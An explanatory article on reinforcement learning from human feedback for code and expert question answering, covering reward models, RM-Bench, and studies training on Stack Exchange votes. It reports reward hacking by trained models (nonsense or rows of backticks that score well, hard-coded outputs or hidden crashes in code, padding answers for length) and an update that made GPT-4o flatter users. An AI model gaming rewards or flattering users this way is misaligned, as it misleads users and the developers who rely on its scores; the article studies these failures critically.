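# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for code and expert question answering: what carries over from general chat

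## How RLHF works and what it assumes about feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. It suits goals that people recognise when they see them but struggle to write down as a formula, such as helpfulness. Researchers tried it on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to language models. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT and treats it as one component of today's post-training, the set of methods that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

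The early feedback on language models came mostly from contractors judging everyday requests. In the data behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, open-ended writing made up about 46% of the prompts on which raters compared answers, and instructions about code were very rare (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Developers now also want feedback on programs, proofs and medical advice, which they get from programmers, scientists and clinicians or infer from forum votes and accepted code edits. Whether RLHF carries over to these tasks depends partly on its mathematical assumptions about the people giving the feedback.

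### From text predictor to trained policy

After pretraining, a language model simply continues the text it is given. Lambert gave the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to state governors and an internet gambling law. Supervised fine-tuning mostly fixes this. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains to predict those answers word by word. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test wrote the answers, and this step used roughly 13,000 prompts.

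Comparing answers is quicker than writing good ones, so the model next produces several answers to each prompt, and raters say which they prefer. A prompt with two answers and a label for the better one is a preference pair. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had asked for absolute scores and found that people could not give consistent fine-grained numbers. Ouyang and colleagues covered 33,000 prompts and asked raters to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

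These pairs train a reward model, a model that scores an answer to a prompt. Developers usually take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. To connect numbers with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

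Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ is the answer the rater rejected, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability $P$. Training tries to minimize the loss, which is $-\log P$ for each pair.

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 and the other answer 1. With a gap of 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. If the rater had chosen the lower-scoring answer, the loss would be about 1.31. Training pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the predicted chance that the rater would choose the other answer, which is 0.27 here and only 0.05 when the gap is 3. Pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore change it very little.

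The Bradley-Terry model predicts which answer a rater will prefer from only the gap between the two answers' scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the first answer the same 73% chance as any other pair one point apart. The zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so a Python function that scores 5 is not necessarily better than a poem that scores 3. Disagreement among raters also brings the fitted scores closer together, whatever its cause. If 73 raters in 100 choose the first answer, the best-fitting gap is 1, whether the other 27 had different tastes or failed to notice that the second answer crashes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls the model "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

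In the last step the language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, practises on new prompts and the reward model scores its answers. No human labels enter here; InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts. The policy trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

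The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ given a prompt $x$. $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, so the first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually taken straight after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

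In practice, developers subtract $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the score of each answer. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, its score drops by 0.23 points when $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 2.3 points when $\beta$ is 1.

The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Ziegler and colleagues intended it to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. Models trained without the penalty often end up writing nonsense that scores well. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

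How much protection the penalty gives depends heavily on $\beta$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the exact solution of the objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so a small error in the scores can almost entirely determine which answer the policy gives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses the same solution to train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes most of the same assumptions.

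RLHF worked well on everyday requests. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Where the reward comes from

The formulas don't specify who supplies the labels. InstructGPT relied on general raters, people hired without any requirement for subject knowledge. A specialist annotator is a paid rater chosen for a relevant degree, job or skill. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators to have a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions and software engineering work experience for code questions.

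Implicit feedback is a by-product of things people do for their own purposes, such as voting on a forum, merging a commit or accepting an edit. It is attractive because there is so much of it. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drew about 15 million preference pairs from votes on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. By comparison, more than 6,400 annotators produced about 40,000 for HelpSteer3.

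A verifiable reward needs no human judgment of the output. A program runs unit tests on the code, or compares the final number with a reference answer, and often returns just 1 or 0. This removes the noise of human labels, but on hard problems the policy may almost never earn a 1. The reward also covers only what someone can write a program to check. In their survey, Liu and colleagues therefore regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF.

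Developers mix these sources of reward. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 that was trained on about a million preference pairs and then on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, relied far more on verifiable rewards but still used preference reward models in its final stage of training. In some newer recipes, developers train a separate model for each subject and then merge them. This mixing makes it hard to credit an improvement in the code a finished model writes to any one source of reward, so controlled comparisons are especially important here.

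### How researchers test a reward model

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the labelled winner higher:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i}) > r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]$$

Each term is 1 when the winner scores higher and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of pairs. Guessing gives 50%. The size of the gap does not matter, so scores of 2 and 1.99 count the same as scores of 2 and 1.

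InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of raters who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of raters whose data was not used in training with 69.6% accuracy. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but a reward model's accuracy could be higher than that. If every pair were equally difficult, raters with this level of agreement would side with the majority about 84% of the time, and a model that always predicted the majority's choice could match individual raters' choices just as often.

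Measuring accuracy against rater labels gives credit for reproducing the raters' mistakes. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test that depends much less on taste, because one answer in each pair is better for a reason that people or programs have checked.

| Part | Prompts | The worse answer | Check | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Questions about facts | The good answer with a factual error planted in it | Human annotators | 129 |
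| Mathematics | Problems from the MATH benchmark | Another attempt by the same model, with a wrong result | Reference answers | 529 |
| Code | Programming tasks from HumanEvalPack | Another attempt by the same model, which fails | Unit tests | 228 |
| Safety | Harmless requests that sound alarming, and harmful ones | A needless refusal, or a harmful reply | Human annotators | 441 |

(The paper's text gives 183 chat items where its own table has 129. The table's total of 1,327 fits the figure of about 1,330 in *AdaJudge* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark.)

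OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both answers for about 79% of the items. The rest are the harmful requests, for which GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored model wrote the harmful reply. Earlier tests often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could score well by recognising the stronger model's style. Using one model for both answers prevents this.

The benchmark also tests for style bias, a preference for length or formatting regardless of content. Every answer has three versions: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each version of the better answer with each version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A pair is "normal" when both answers have the same style, "easy" when the better answer is longer or more formatted, and "hard" when the worse answer is.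 A reward model that gave higher scores only for length and formatting would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows how little a reward model's scores can differ between correct and false answers. One model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat that names quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, and 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between 4.66 and 4.48 amounts to a 54% preference for the longer false sentence over the correct one.

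In 2024, the best of nearly 40 reward models in the original study, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%. It got 89.0% of easy pairs right, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. On the hard pairs in mathematics and code it scored 28.4% and 30.7%, much worse than chance. A year later, Wang and colleagues of the HelpSteer3 project reported 82.4% overall for an ordinary reward model. They reached 85.5% with one that writes a critique before scoring and averages 32 attempts. Each attempt took more than a hundred times as much computation as the ordinary model did.

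The original RM-Bench study found a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' scores on the benchmark and the performance of policies trained on them, compared with 0.21 for an older benchmark. However, the result is based on only four reward models and fell short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). The code part of RM-Bench also scores only correctness, so a reward model gets no credit for learning to value helpful comments and tidy style, as working programmers do.

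### Six assumptions

The formulas rely on six unstated assumptions about people and answers, listed below. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) discusses most of them as problems for RLHF in general. All six probably hold less well for technical work.

1. Raters can tell which answer is better. To judge a poem it is more or less enough to read it. To judge a function, a rater has to work out what it does on inputs that nobody has tried, and to judge a dosage the rater has to know some pharmacology. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, and another in which people overlooked security holes that a code assistant had introduced. They also give a small piece of arithmetic. Suppose answers of type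 A are always plainly worth 1, while answers of type B are worth 10 but raters see this only 40% of the time and otherwise take them for worthless. A then wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to favour A.

2. Raters agree enough for developers to pool their labels. The Bradley-Terry formula contains a single $r$, so it treats every label as a noisy reading of one shared preference. In three early projects, all on general tasks, agreement ran from 63% to 77%. One repair, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, multiplies the score gap by a number for each rater's reliability. With a gap of 1, a rater whose number is 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one whose number is 0.2 does so 55% of the time. Even this is crude, since the same person may be a sound judge of database queries and a poor one of cryptography. Pooling does most damage where few raters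 have the relevant knowledge. If one rater in five spots the memory leak, the other four outvote that rater.

3. Their choice reflects quality, not exposure or style. An answer that appears early on a forum has longer to collect votes than one that appears late, and a developer can accept only an edit that the tool has displayed. Paid raters see both answers side by side, but they take shortcuts. Some of the raters who worked for Ziegler and colleagues seem to have checked whether a summary copied its source, as a quick test of accuracy, and the trained models duly became what the paper calls "smart copiers", which lift whole sentences from the article. The less a rater understands of a technical answer, the more tempting such shortcuts become, and length and neat headings are always visible.

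4. One score can sum up quality. Chat answers have several virtues too, but in technical work the virtues come apart more sharply. A patch can pass every test and be unreadable, and a medical reply can be accurate and still miss that the patient should go to hospital tonight. Separate scores do not automatically solve this. In the RM-Bench study Liu and colleagues examined a reward model that gives one mark for correctness and another for verbosity. Its correctness marks separated good answers from bad ones only in the safety part. In mathematics and code the two groups overlapped heavily.

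5. The reward model stays accurate on the answers the trained policy produces. A pairwise accuracy describes answers like the ones in the test, whereas optimisation seeks out whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any that a rater has seen. One remedy is to collect fresh labels while the policy trains. When Ziegler and colleagues did this for summaries of online posts, raters preferred the result 71% of the time to a policy that had trained on fixed labels; for simple changes of writing style it made no difference. Code offers many ways to look right and be wrong, such as hard-coding the expected output or hiding a crash inside an error handler, and a reward model that never met the trick has no particular reason to score it low. The drift penalty is limited help here, since one changed character can break a program.

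6. Judgment learned in one subject holds in another. No developer can collect ratings on everything, so every general reward model relies on transfer: better performance in one subject as a result of training in another. The early signs were encouraging. InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it after seeing hardly any such instructions, though Ouyang and colleagues judged this from informal probing. In the WorldPM study Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone, and on general preference tests it did about as well as one that had trained on the whole network. On the other side, the Skywork reward model that got 95.7% of RM-Bench's safety pairs right managed 54.5% in code. A reward model can learn from chat that clear, well-organised answers win, and that lesson has little bearing on whether a program runs.

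## Training on Stack Overflow votes

Stack Overflow has collected votes on programming answers since 2008, which makes it an obvious source of cheap feedback on technical writing. Users can vote an answer up or down, and the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted. From 2023 to early 2025, several research groups tried to turn these votes and acceptances into rewards for training language models. The models had between 125 million and 7 billion parameters and are long out of date, but many of the problems the groups ran into came from the votes.

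### Two ways to turn votes into scores

An answer's raw vote count depends on how many people see it as well as on its quality. An answer with forty votes may be excellent, or it may be a mediocre answer to a question that a million people have looked up. In *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024) tried two ways of converting vote counts into scores on the same data.

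Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk calculated the regression score by dividing an answer's votes by the number of answers to its question, then clipping outliers and scaling the results to lie between −1 and 1. They trained a reward model to predict this score. Busy questions attract more answers, so the division adjusts for popularity, but only very roughly. Before scaling, an answer with 90 votes on a question with three answers gets 30, while the only answer to an obscure question, with 4 votes, gets 4 however good it is.

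The logarithmic score uses a scale that researchers at Anthropic had introduced in 2021. For an answer with $v$ votes,

$$s = \begin{cases} \lceil \log_2(1+v) \rceil + a & \text{if } v \ge 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } v < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding up.

| Votes | Score | Score if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | −1 | −1 |
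| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2–3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 4 |
| 8–15 | 4 | 5 |

An accepted answer with 3 votes scores 3 (2 for its votes and 1 for being accepted), the same as an unaccepted answer with 7 votes. The asker's acceptance is therefore worth roughly as much as doubling the votes, which is 4 extra votes for an answer with 3 and 512 extra for an answer with 511.

A second reward model was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers to the same question. The loss uses only which answer scored higher, and taking logarithms doesn't change that order, so only the rounding and the bonus can make a label differ from the order of the raw votes. Rounding turns 4 votes against 7 into a tie, and the bonus lets an accepted answer with 4 votes beat an unaccepted one with 7.

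### What the reward models learned

The policy was GPT Neo 125M, an open model less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk trained it on 6,946 questions about API usage (how to call a Python library's functions) and kept 1,000 later questions for validation. They removed every question and answer that contained a code block, because they knew of no established way to measure the quality of generated code. The remaining answers gave programming advice in prose, which could not be checked by running it.

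The human answers yielded only 1,804 comparisons. To get more, the researchers had the fine-tuned model write 6,872 answers to questions that had only one human answer, and treated the model's answers as bad. Each received a random score close to −0.5 in the regression data and served as a negative example in the paired data. Treating them as bad was reasonable for such a small model, since most of what it wrote was uninformative or wrong.

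The reward models reached validation accuracies of 93% (regression) and 95% (pairs), but much of this may have come from telling human answers from generated ones. If the validation pairs had the same mix as the training pairs, 79% of them included a generated answer. A reward model that always spotted the generated answer and guessed at random on the other pairs would score about 90%. To reach 95%, it would need to get only 76% of the pairs of human answers right. The 93% is even less informative about human answers, because a prediction counts as correct whenever its sign is right. Nearly all generated answers had negative targets and most forum answers have positive votes, so a model that only detected generated text would do very well.

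Only the regression reward model produced a usable policy in reinforcement learning. The pairwise reward model was more accurate, but training with it did not converge, and the policy began to repeat words and write incoherent sentences. The scale of the rewards may be part of the reason. The pairwise scores varied about ten times as widely as the regression scores, and the paper gives a single starting value, 0.2, for the strength of the drift penalty. The penalty would therefore have been much weaker relative to the pairwise scores, at least until the software adjusted it during training.

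The successful run changed the usual text metrics very little:

| Average over ten attempts | 125M, fine-tuned | 125M, after RL | 2.7B, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SacreBLEU | 0.0484 | 0.0489 | 0.0455 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.1903 | 0.1884 | 0.1906 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.0237 | 0.0230 | 0.0275 |
| BERTScore | 0.9483 | 0.9493 | 0.9417 |
| Regression reward | 0.126 | 0.187 | −0.112 |
| Pairwise reward | −0.017 | 0.396 | −0.037 |

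SacreBLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a human one, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare their meanings. Reinforcement learning raised two of these four metrics slightly and lowered the other two slightly. The regression reward was bound to rise, because the policy was trained on it. The rise of 0.41 in the pairwise reward is more interesting, because that reward was not used to train this policy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it amounts to a 60% preference for the new answers. But both reward models had learned to give lower scores to text that resembled the fine-tuned model's output, so the policy could raise both scores just by producing text less like that output. When the researchers took the best of ten attempts, the policy's regression reward was no higher than before reinforcement learning (0.371 against 0.375).

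The two reward models' rankings of answers correlated only weakly, although both models started from the same fine-tuned model and the same votes. How the votes were converted evidently had a large influence on what the models learned.

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk also marked the generated answers to 100 questions as useful or not, and measured how near the top each metric ranked the first useful one, where a score of 1 means always at the top. On the trained policy's answers, the regression reward scored highest at 0.43, just ahead of ROUGE-2 at 0.42, and the pairwise reward scored 0.35. On the fine-tuned model's answers, ROUGE-1 scored 0.45 and the regression reward 0.39. These results are moderately encouraging because a reward model, unlike ROUGE, does not need a human answer to compare with. However, the paper does not report what share of each policy's answers were useful, so it is unclear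 whether people would have noticed any improvement.

### StackLLaMA and a larger follow-up

A year earlier, Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023) had published *StackLlama*, a demonstration with Meta's LLaMA 7B. They used the whole Stack Exchange network, including mathematics and physics, and left the code in. Their reward model compared only human answers, so it couldn't gain accuracy by detecting generated text. The public dataset, *StackExchange Paired*, has more than 10 million pairs, with at most ten from any question so that the busiest threads don't dominate. They trained the reward model on 100,000 pairs and held out another 50,000 for testing. According to Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a guide to the same pipeline, predicting which of two answers ranks higher works better in practice than predicting a rating. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk found the reverse, which suggests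 that the settings or the small dataset contributed to their failed run.

In some StackLLaMA training runs, the reward suddenly jumped while the policy wrote little except rows of backticks, the characters that open a code block. Answers with code usually outrank answers without it on Stack Exchange, and the reward model had learned to favor code blocks even when they contained no code. Beeching and colleagues saw the problem fairly rarely and expected the drift penalty to prevent it in general. Hugging Face's model card, *Llama-se-rl-peft*, describes the aim as answers that would be "highly rated" on Stack Exchange. It warns that the answers may be incorrect and rules out using the model to replace human expertise.

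Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk's group at ITMO University in Saint Petersburg then repeated its experiment with Llama 7B, training on 28,484 questions about Python basics (Gorbatovski, Razin and colleagues, 2024, *Improving question answering in programming domain with pretrained language model finetuning*). They dropped the regression score because votes depend too much on timing and on the number of answers. At first they also labelled generated answers as bad, which had worked in the first study because that model wrote badly. But when they read Llama's answers they found them acceptable, and the labels did not help.

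They replaced the generated answers with machine paraphrases of forum answers, which inherited the originals' scores. This gave 6,166 pairs of original answers and more than 90,000 pairs with at least one paraphrase. Reward models trained only on original pairs ranked 68% or 75% of those pairs correctly, depending on a setting. With paraphrases added, accuracy on original pairs rose to between 91% and 95%. More varied training data may explain some of that rise, but so may leakage. If a paraphrase of a test answer was in the training data, the reward model could recognise the answer without assessing its quality. The 68–75% range is probably the better guide to how well such a reward model predicts votes on new answers.

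Evaluators then rated each policy's answers to 100 questions, with three answers per question. They found 45.8% of the answers relevant, correct and useful after reinforcement learning, compared with 42.4% after fine-tuning alone. With about 300 answers per policy, the standard error of the difference is around 4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Length as a shortcut

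In the original StackLLaMA setting, much of the apparent improvement was extra length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B models on 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs and, for comparison, on two non-technical datasets, one of web question answering with human labels and one of general conversation with machine-made labels.

Always choosing the longer answer predicts the winning Stack Exchange answer 59.6% of the time. The reward model was right 70% of the time, and its scores correlated with length at 0.55 among answers to the same question. After reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 203 to 257 tokens (word fragments).

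Singhal and colleagues compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training to separate the effect of length from other changes. On Stack Exchange, 53% of the gain in reward remained, compared with 27% for conversation and 2% for web questions. Technical answers may have more features besides length that a reward model can use. But the fine-tuned Stack Exchange model was already writing close to the maximum length, so it could gain little by writing more.

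The researchers then threw away the learned reward model and rewarded length alone:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{250} - 1\right|$$

A reward based only on length gives an answer of 250 tokens a score of 1 and an answer of 125 tokens a score of 0.5. AI judges preferred the policy trained on this reward to the fine-tuned model 59% of the time. The policy trained on votes won 58% of the time, and picking the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model won 57%. On this test, a reward learned from 100,000 human comparisons did no better than one that measured only length. The judges were OpenAI models used in place of human raters, and they may themselves favour longer answers.

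Balancing the data produced the most hopeful result. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, and its correlation with length disappeared. The policy trained on it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the model's answers before reinforcement learning, and the judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. The less accurate reward model thus produced a better policy, probably because some of the lost accuracy had come from relying on length. Balancing the conversation data did not remove the correlation with length.

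Training on votes does not always favour long answers. In the ITMO study, the reward measured how similar the answer was to the question in a search model's internal representation, and Gorbatovski and colleagues had to penalise answers under 40 tokens to stop the policy from replying just "Yes" or "No".

### What a vote measures

Comparing answers to the same question removes some of the distortions in votes, because the question's age and popularity are the same for both answers and cannot explain why one has more votes. The regression score is still affected by age and popularity because it compares answers across questions. A question from 2010, for example, has had many more years of visitors than one from 2021.

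Comparing answers in pairs does not remove the effect of the order in which they were posted. Suppose 1 visitor in 100 votes for a fair answer and 2 in 100 vote for a better one. The fair answer is posted first and gets 10,000 views before the better one arrives, and then both get 5,000 more. The fair answer ends with 150 votes and the better one with 100, so the training label is wrong. Neither of Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk's conversions uses dates, and both preserve the early answer's lead. Stack Overflow's layout adds to the effect because the site lists answers by score by default, so visitors see the leading answers first. Until 2021, it also pinned the accepted answer to the top. Nearly all the answers in the 2024 studies' training data were posted or received votes while it did so.

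One common filter requires a clear margin in votes between answers. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) filtered 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, keeping questions on which at least one answer had 30% more upvotes than another. This removes questions with only near-ties, but the example above would pass because the fair answer leads by 50%. A stricter rule keeps a pair only if the later answer has more votes, since it had less time to collect them. That rule would discard the example, but also many correctly labelled pairs. Usable pairs are already scarcer than the size of the site suggests, because more than half of Python questions have fewer than two answers.

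Voters also differ in what they want and what they know. Suppose a question about parsing dates has two answers, a one-line fix and a longer answer that handles time zones, and 90 generalists and 10 specialists each vote for one. If 60% of the generalists choose the quick fix and every specialist chooses the longer answer, the quick fix wins by 54 votes to 46 and is labeled the better answer. That label may be right for a beginner's assistant but probably isn't for a tool that writes production code. The accepted-answer bonus gives extra weight to the asker, who knows best whether the answer solved the problem but often knows least about the subject. The voters are also unrepresentative of future users. StackLLaMA's model card cites the site's 2022 survey, in which most respondents were white or European men aged 25 to 34.

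### Outdated answers and conflicting preferences

*Aligning LLMs through Multi-perspective User Preference Ranking-based Feedback for Programming Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses two of these problems. An accepted answer may suit only the asker, and a good answer may go out of date but keep its votes. In the paper's example of a page request in Python, the asker accepted an answer with 586 votes that works only in Python 2, while another answer, with 745 votes, works in Python 3.

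Their method ranks all the answers to a question by a weighted sum of three scores. For an answer with $v$ votes, two of them are

$$s_q = \frac{(v - v_a) - \bar{v}}{d} \qquad\qquad s_u = \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

where $v_a$ is the accepted answer's votes, and $\bar v$, $d$, $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ are the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the votes on that question. The paper intends $s_q$ to bring in the asker's perspective and $s_u$ the community's. The third is a content score from another language model, which multiplies together a number below 1 for each token and so tends to favour shorter answers.

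As printed, the formula for $s_q$ does not let the asker's choice affect how answers are ranked. Within one question, $v_a$, $\bar v$ and $d$ are the same for every answer, so $s_q$ ranks the answers by votes, as $s_u$ does. The asker and the voters can also agree when $s_q$ is far from zero. For example, if an accepted answer has 10 votes and its only rival has none, everyone agrees, yet the accepted answer gets −1. The paper treats values far from zero as disagreement when it looks at about 2,000 entries and finds a significant divergence. Its claim that askers and voters often differ is plausible, but this measurement does not establish it.

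The training step is sounder. The policy learns to make the top-ranked answer more probable than all the others, then the next one more probable than those below it, and so on. With two answers, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. Training on whole rankings uses more of the information in a thread than training on isolated pairs, and it needs no separate reward model.

To correct outdated answers, the method finds the most similar question in its collection and adds it and its answer to the prompt as an example. This can supply a newer function name. However, the search selects by similarity and does not explicitly prioritize recent answers, so it may also retrieve another outdated one.

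The full method raised Code Llama 7B's BLEU score, another measure of phrases shared with human answers, from 11.86 to 22.86. GPT-4 scored only 13.04, but BLEU favors answers that resemble Stack Overflow posts. When Yang and colleagues removed one component at a time, the score fell to 14.62 without the ranking stage, 21.66 without retrieval, and 22.16 without $s_q$. The ranking stage also trains the policy to imitate the top answer word for word, so not all of its contribution comes from learning preferences.

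One of the paper's examples shows that resemblance does not guarantee correctness. Asked how to force Python's package installer, pip, to reinstall the current version of a package, the original Code Llama gave the right option, `--force-reinstall`. The trained model recommended `--upgrade`, which normally does not reinstall a package that is already up to date.

A conference version, *Multi-perspective Preference Alignment of LLMs for Programming-Community Question Answering* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), keeps the three-part design and reports the same main gains. The WorldPM project, also from 2025, used forum votes at a far larger scale, with models of up to 72 billion parameters.

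Commercial chat products also collect user votes, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* recounts, the company had added a reward based on those buttons, and it outweighed the main rewards during reinforcement learning. The new model did well on offline benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers had noticed that it "felt off", but no test before release measured flattery.

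## Forum-trained reward models tested on other tasks

The Stack Overflow studies trained and tested their models on similar kinds of questions. A harder test is to use a reward model trained on forum votes to score something else, such as a summary or a chatbot's answer to a physics problem. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2021, and Alibaba's Qwen team tried it again in 2025 with more data and a much wider set of tests.

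### Preference-model pre-training

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) added a stage called preference-model pre-training to the usual training of a reward model. After the language model has learned to predict text, and before it trains on a small set of expensive human comparisons, it trains on millions of cheap comparisons from public websites. About 5.8 million pairs came from Stack Exchange, scored on the logarithmic vote scale that Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk later borrowed. Another 1.1 million were pairs of Reddit comments, ordered by votes. The last 1.4 million came from Wikipedia pages where an editor had undone suspected vandalism, and the repaired text counted as the better version.

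Askell and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on seven datasets that bore little resemblance to the earlier training data. One contained summaries that people had ranked, one required choosing the sentence that most sensibly continues a description of an event, and five contained ethical judgments.

The obvious way to use a pair of answers is to train the model to score the winner, A, above the loser, B. Askell and colleagues called this ranked training, and found that a different use of the same pairs worked better. They put a word in front of each answer and turned every pair into two comparisons:

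- "GOOD: A" should score higher than "BAD: A".
- "BAD: B" should score higher than "GOOD: B".

Each comparison contains the same answer twice, so the model learns which word suits the answer and never has to rank one answer above another directly. Answers of middling quality win about as often as they lose, so the two labels roughly cancel out and the scores stay close together.

After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models previously trained on these binary labels were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than models previously trained on rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points. The results varied a good deal between datasets.

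Askell and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned one group's ranking must unlearn part of it when the next group ranks things differently. To test this on synthetic data, they gave 676 two-letter symbols an arbitrary order, scrambled it with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, pre-trained a model on each scrambled version, and then fine-tuned all the models on the original order. The more scrambled the first order, the more fine-tuning data the model needed, and beyond a certain point pre-training was worse than no pre-training. Pre-training on binary labels, which called the top half of the symbols good and the bottom half bad, worked about as well as pre-training on a moderately scrambled order. Developers rarely know in advance how closely forum voters match their raters, so binary labels are the safer choice, although a ranking that closely matched the final task would work better.

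With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters but had no effect on smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less.

Models trained on the forum data only to pick the better of two texts usually ended up worse than models that skipped the forum training stage, perhaps because they had learned trivial features such as length. Askell and colleagues fixed this by also training the model to predict the better text word by word. Training on that prediction alone, without comparisons, did about as well as skipping the stage, so the votes must have contributed something beyond extra text.

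None of the seven final tasks is technical, so the study is evidence that votes from a largely technical site help a model judge summaries and everyday situations. It doesn't test whether they help a model judge code. In a separate experiment, Askell and colleagues trained models to tell working Python functions from failing ones, using about 500,000 functions with unit tests and no forum votes. There, learning from comparisons was hardly better than imitating the working code.

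### Which forum, and which subject

For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues began by comparing forums, training the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs from each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and then on separate parts of Stack Exchange.

| Source of votes | Human preference | Checkable answers | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 60.7 |
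| Stack Exchange, all boards | 62.8 | 62.1 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 |
| Stack Overflow only | 63.3 | 63.0 | 74.9 |
| All other boards | 62.7 | 62.0 | 72.3 |

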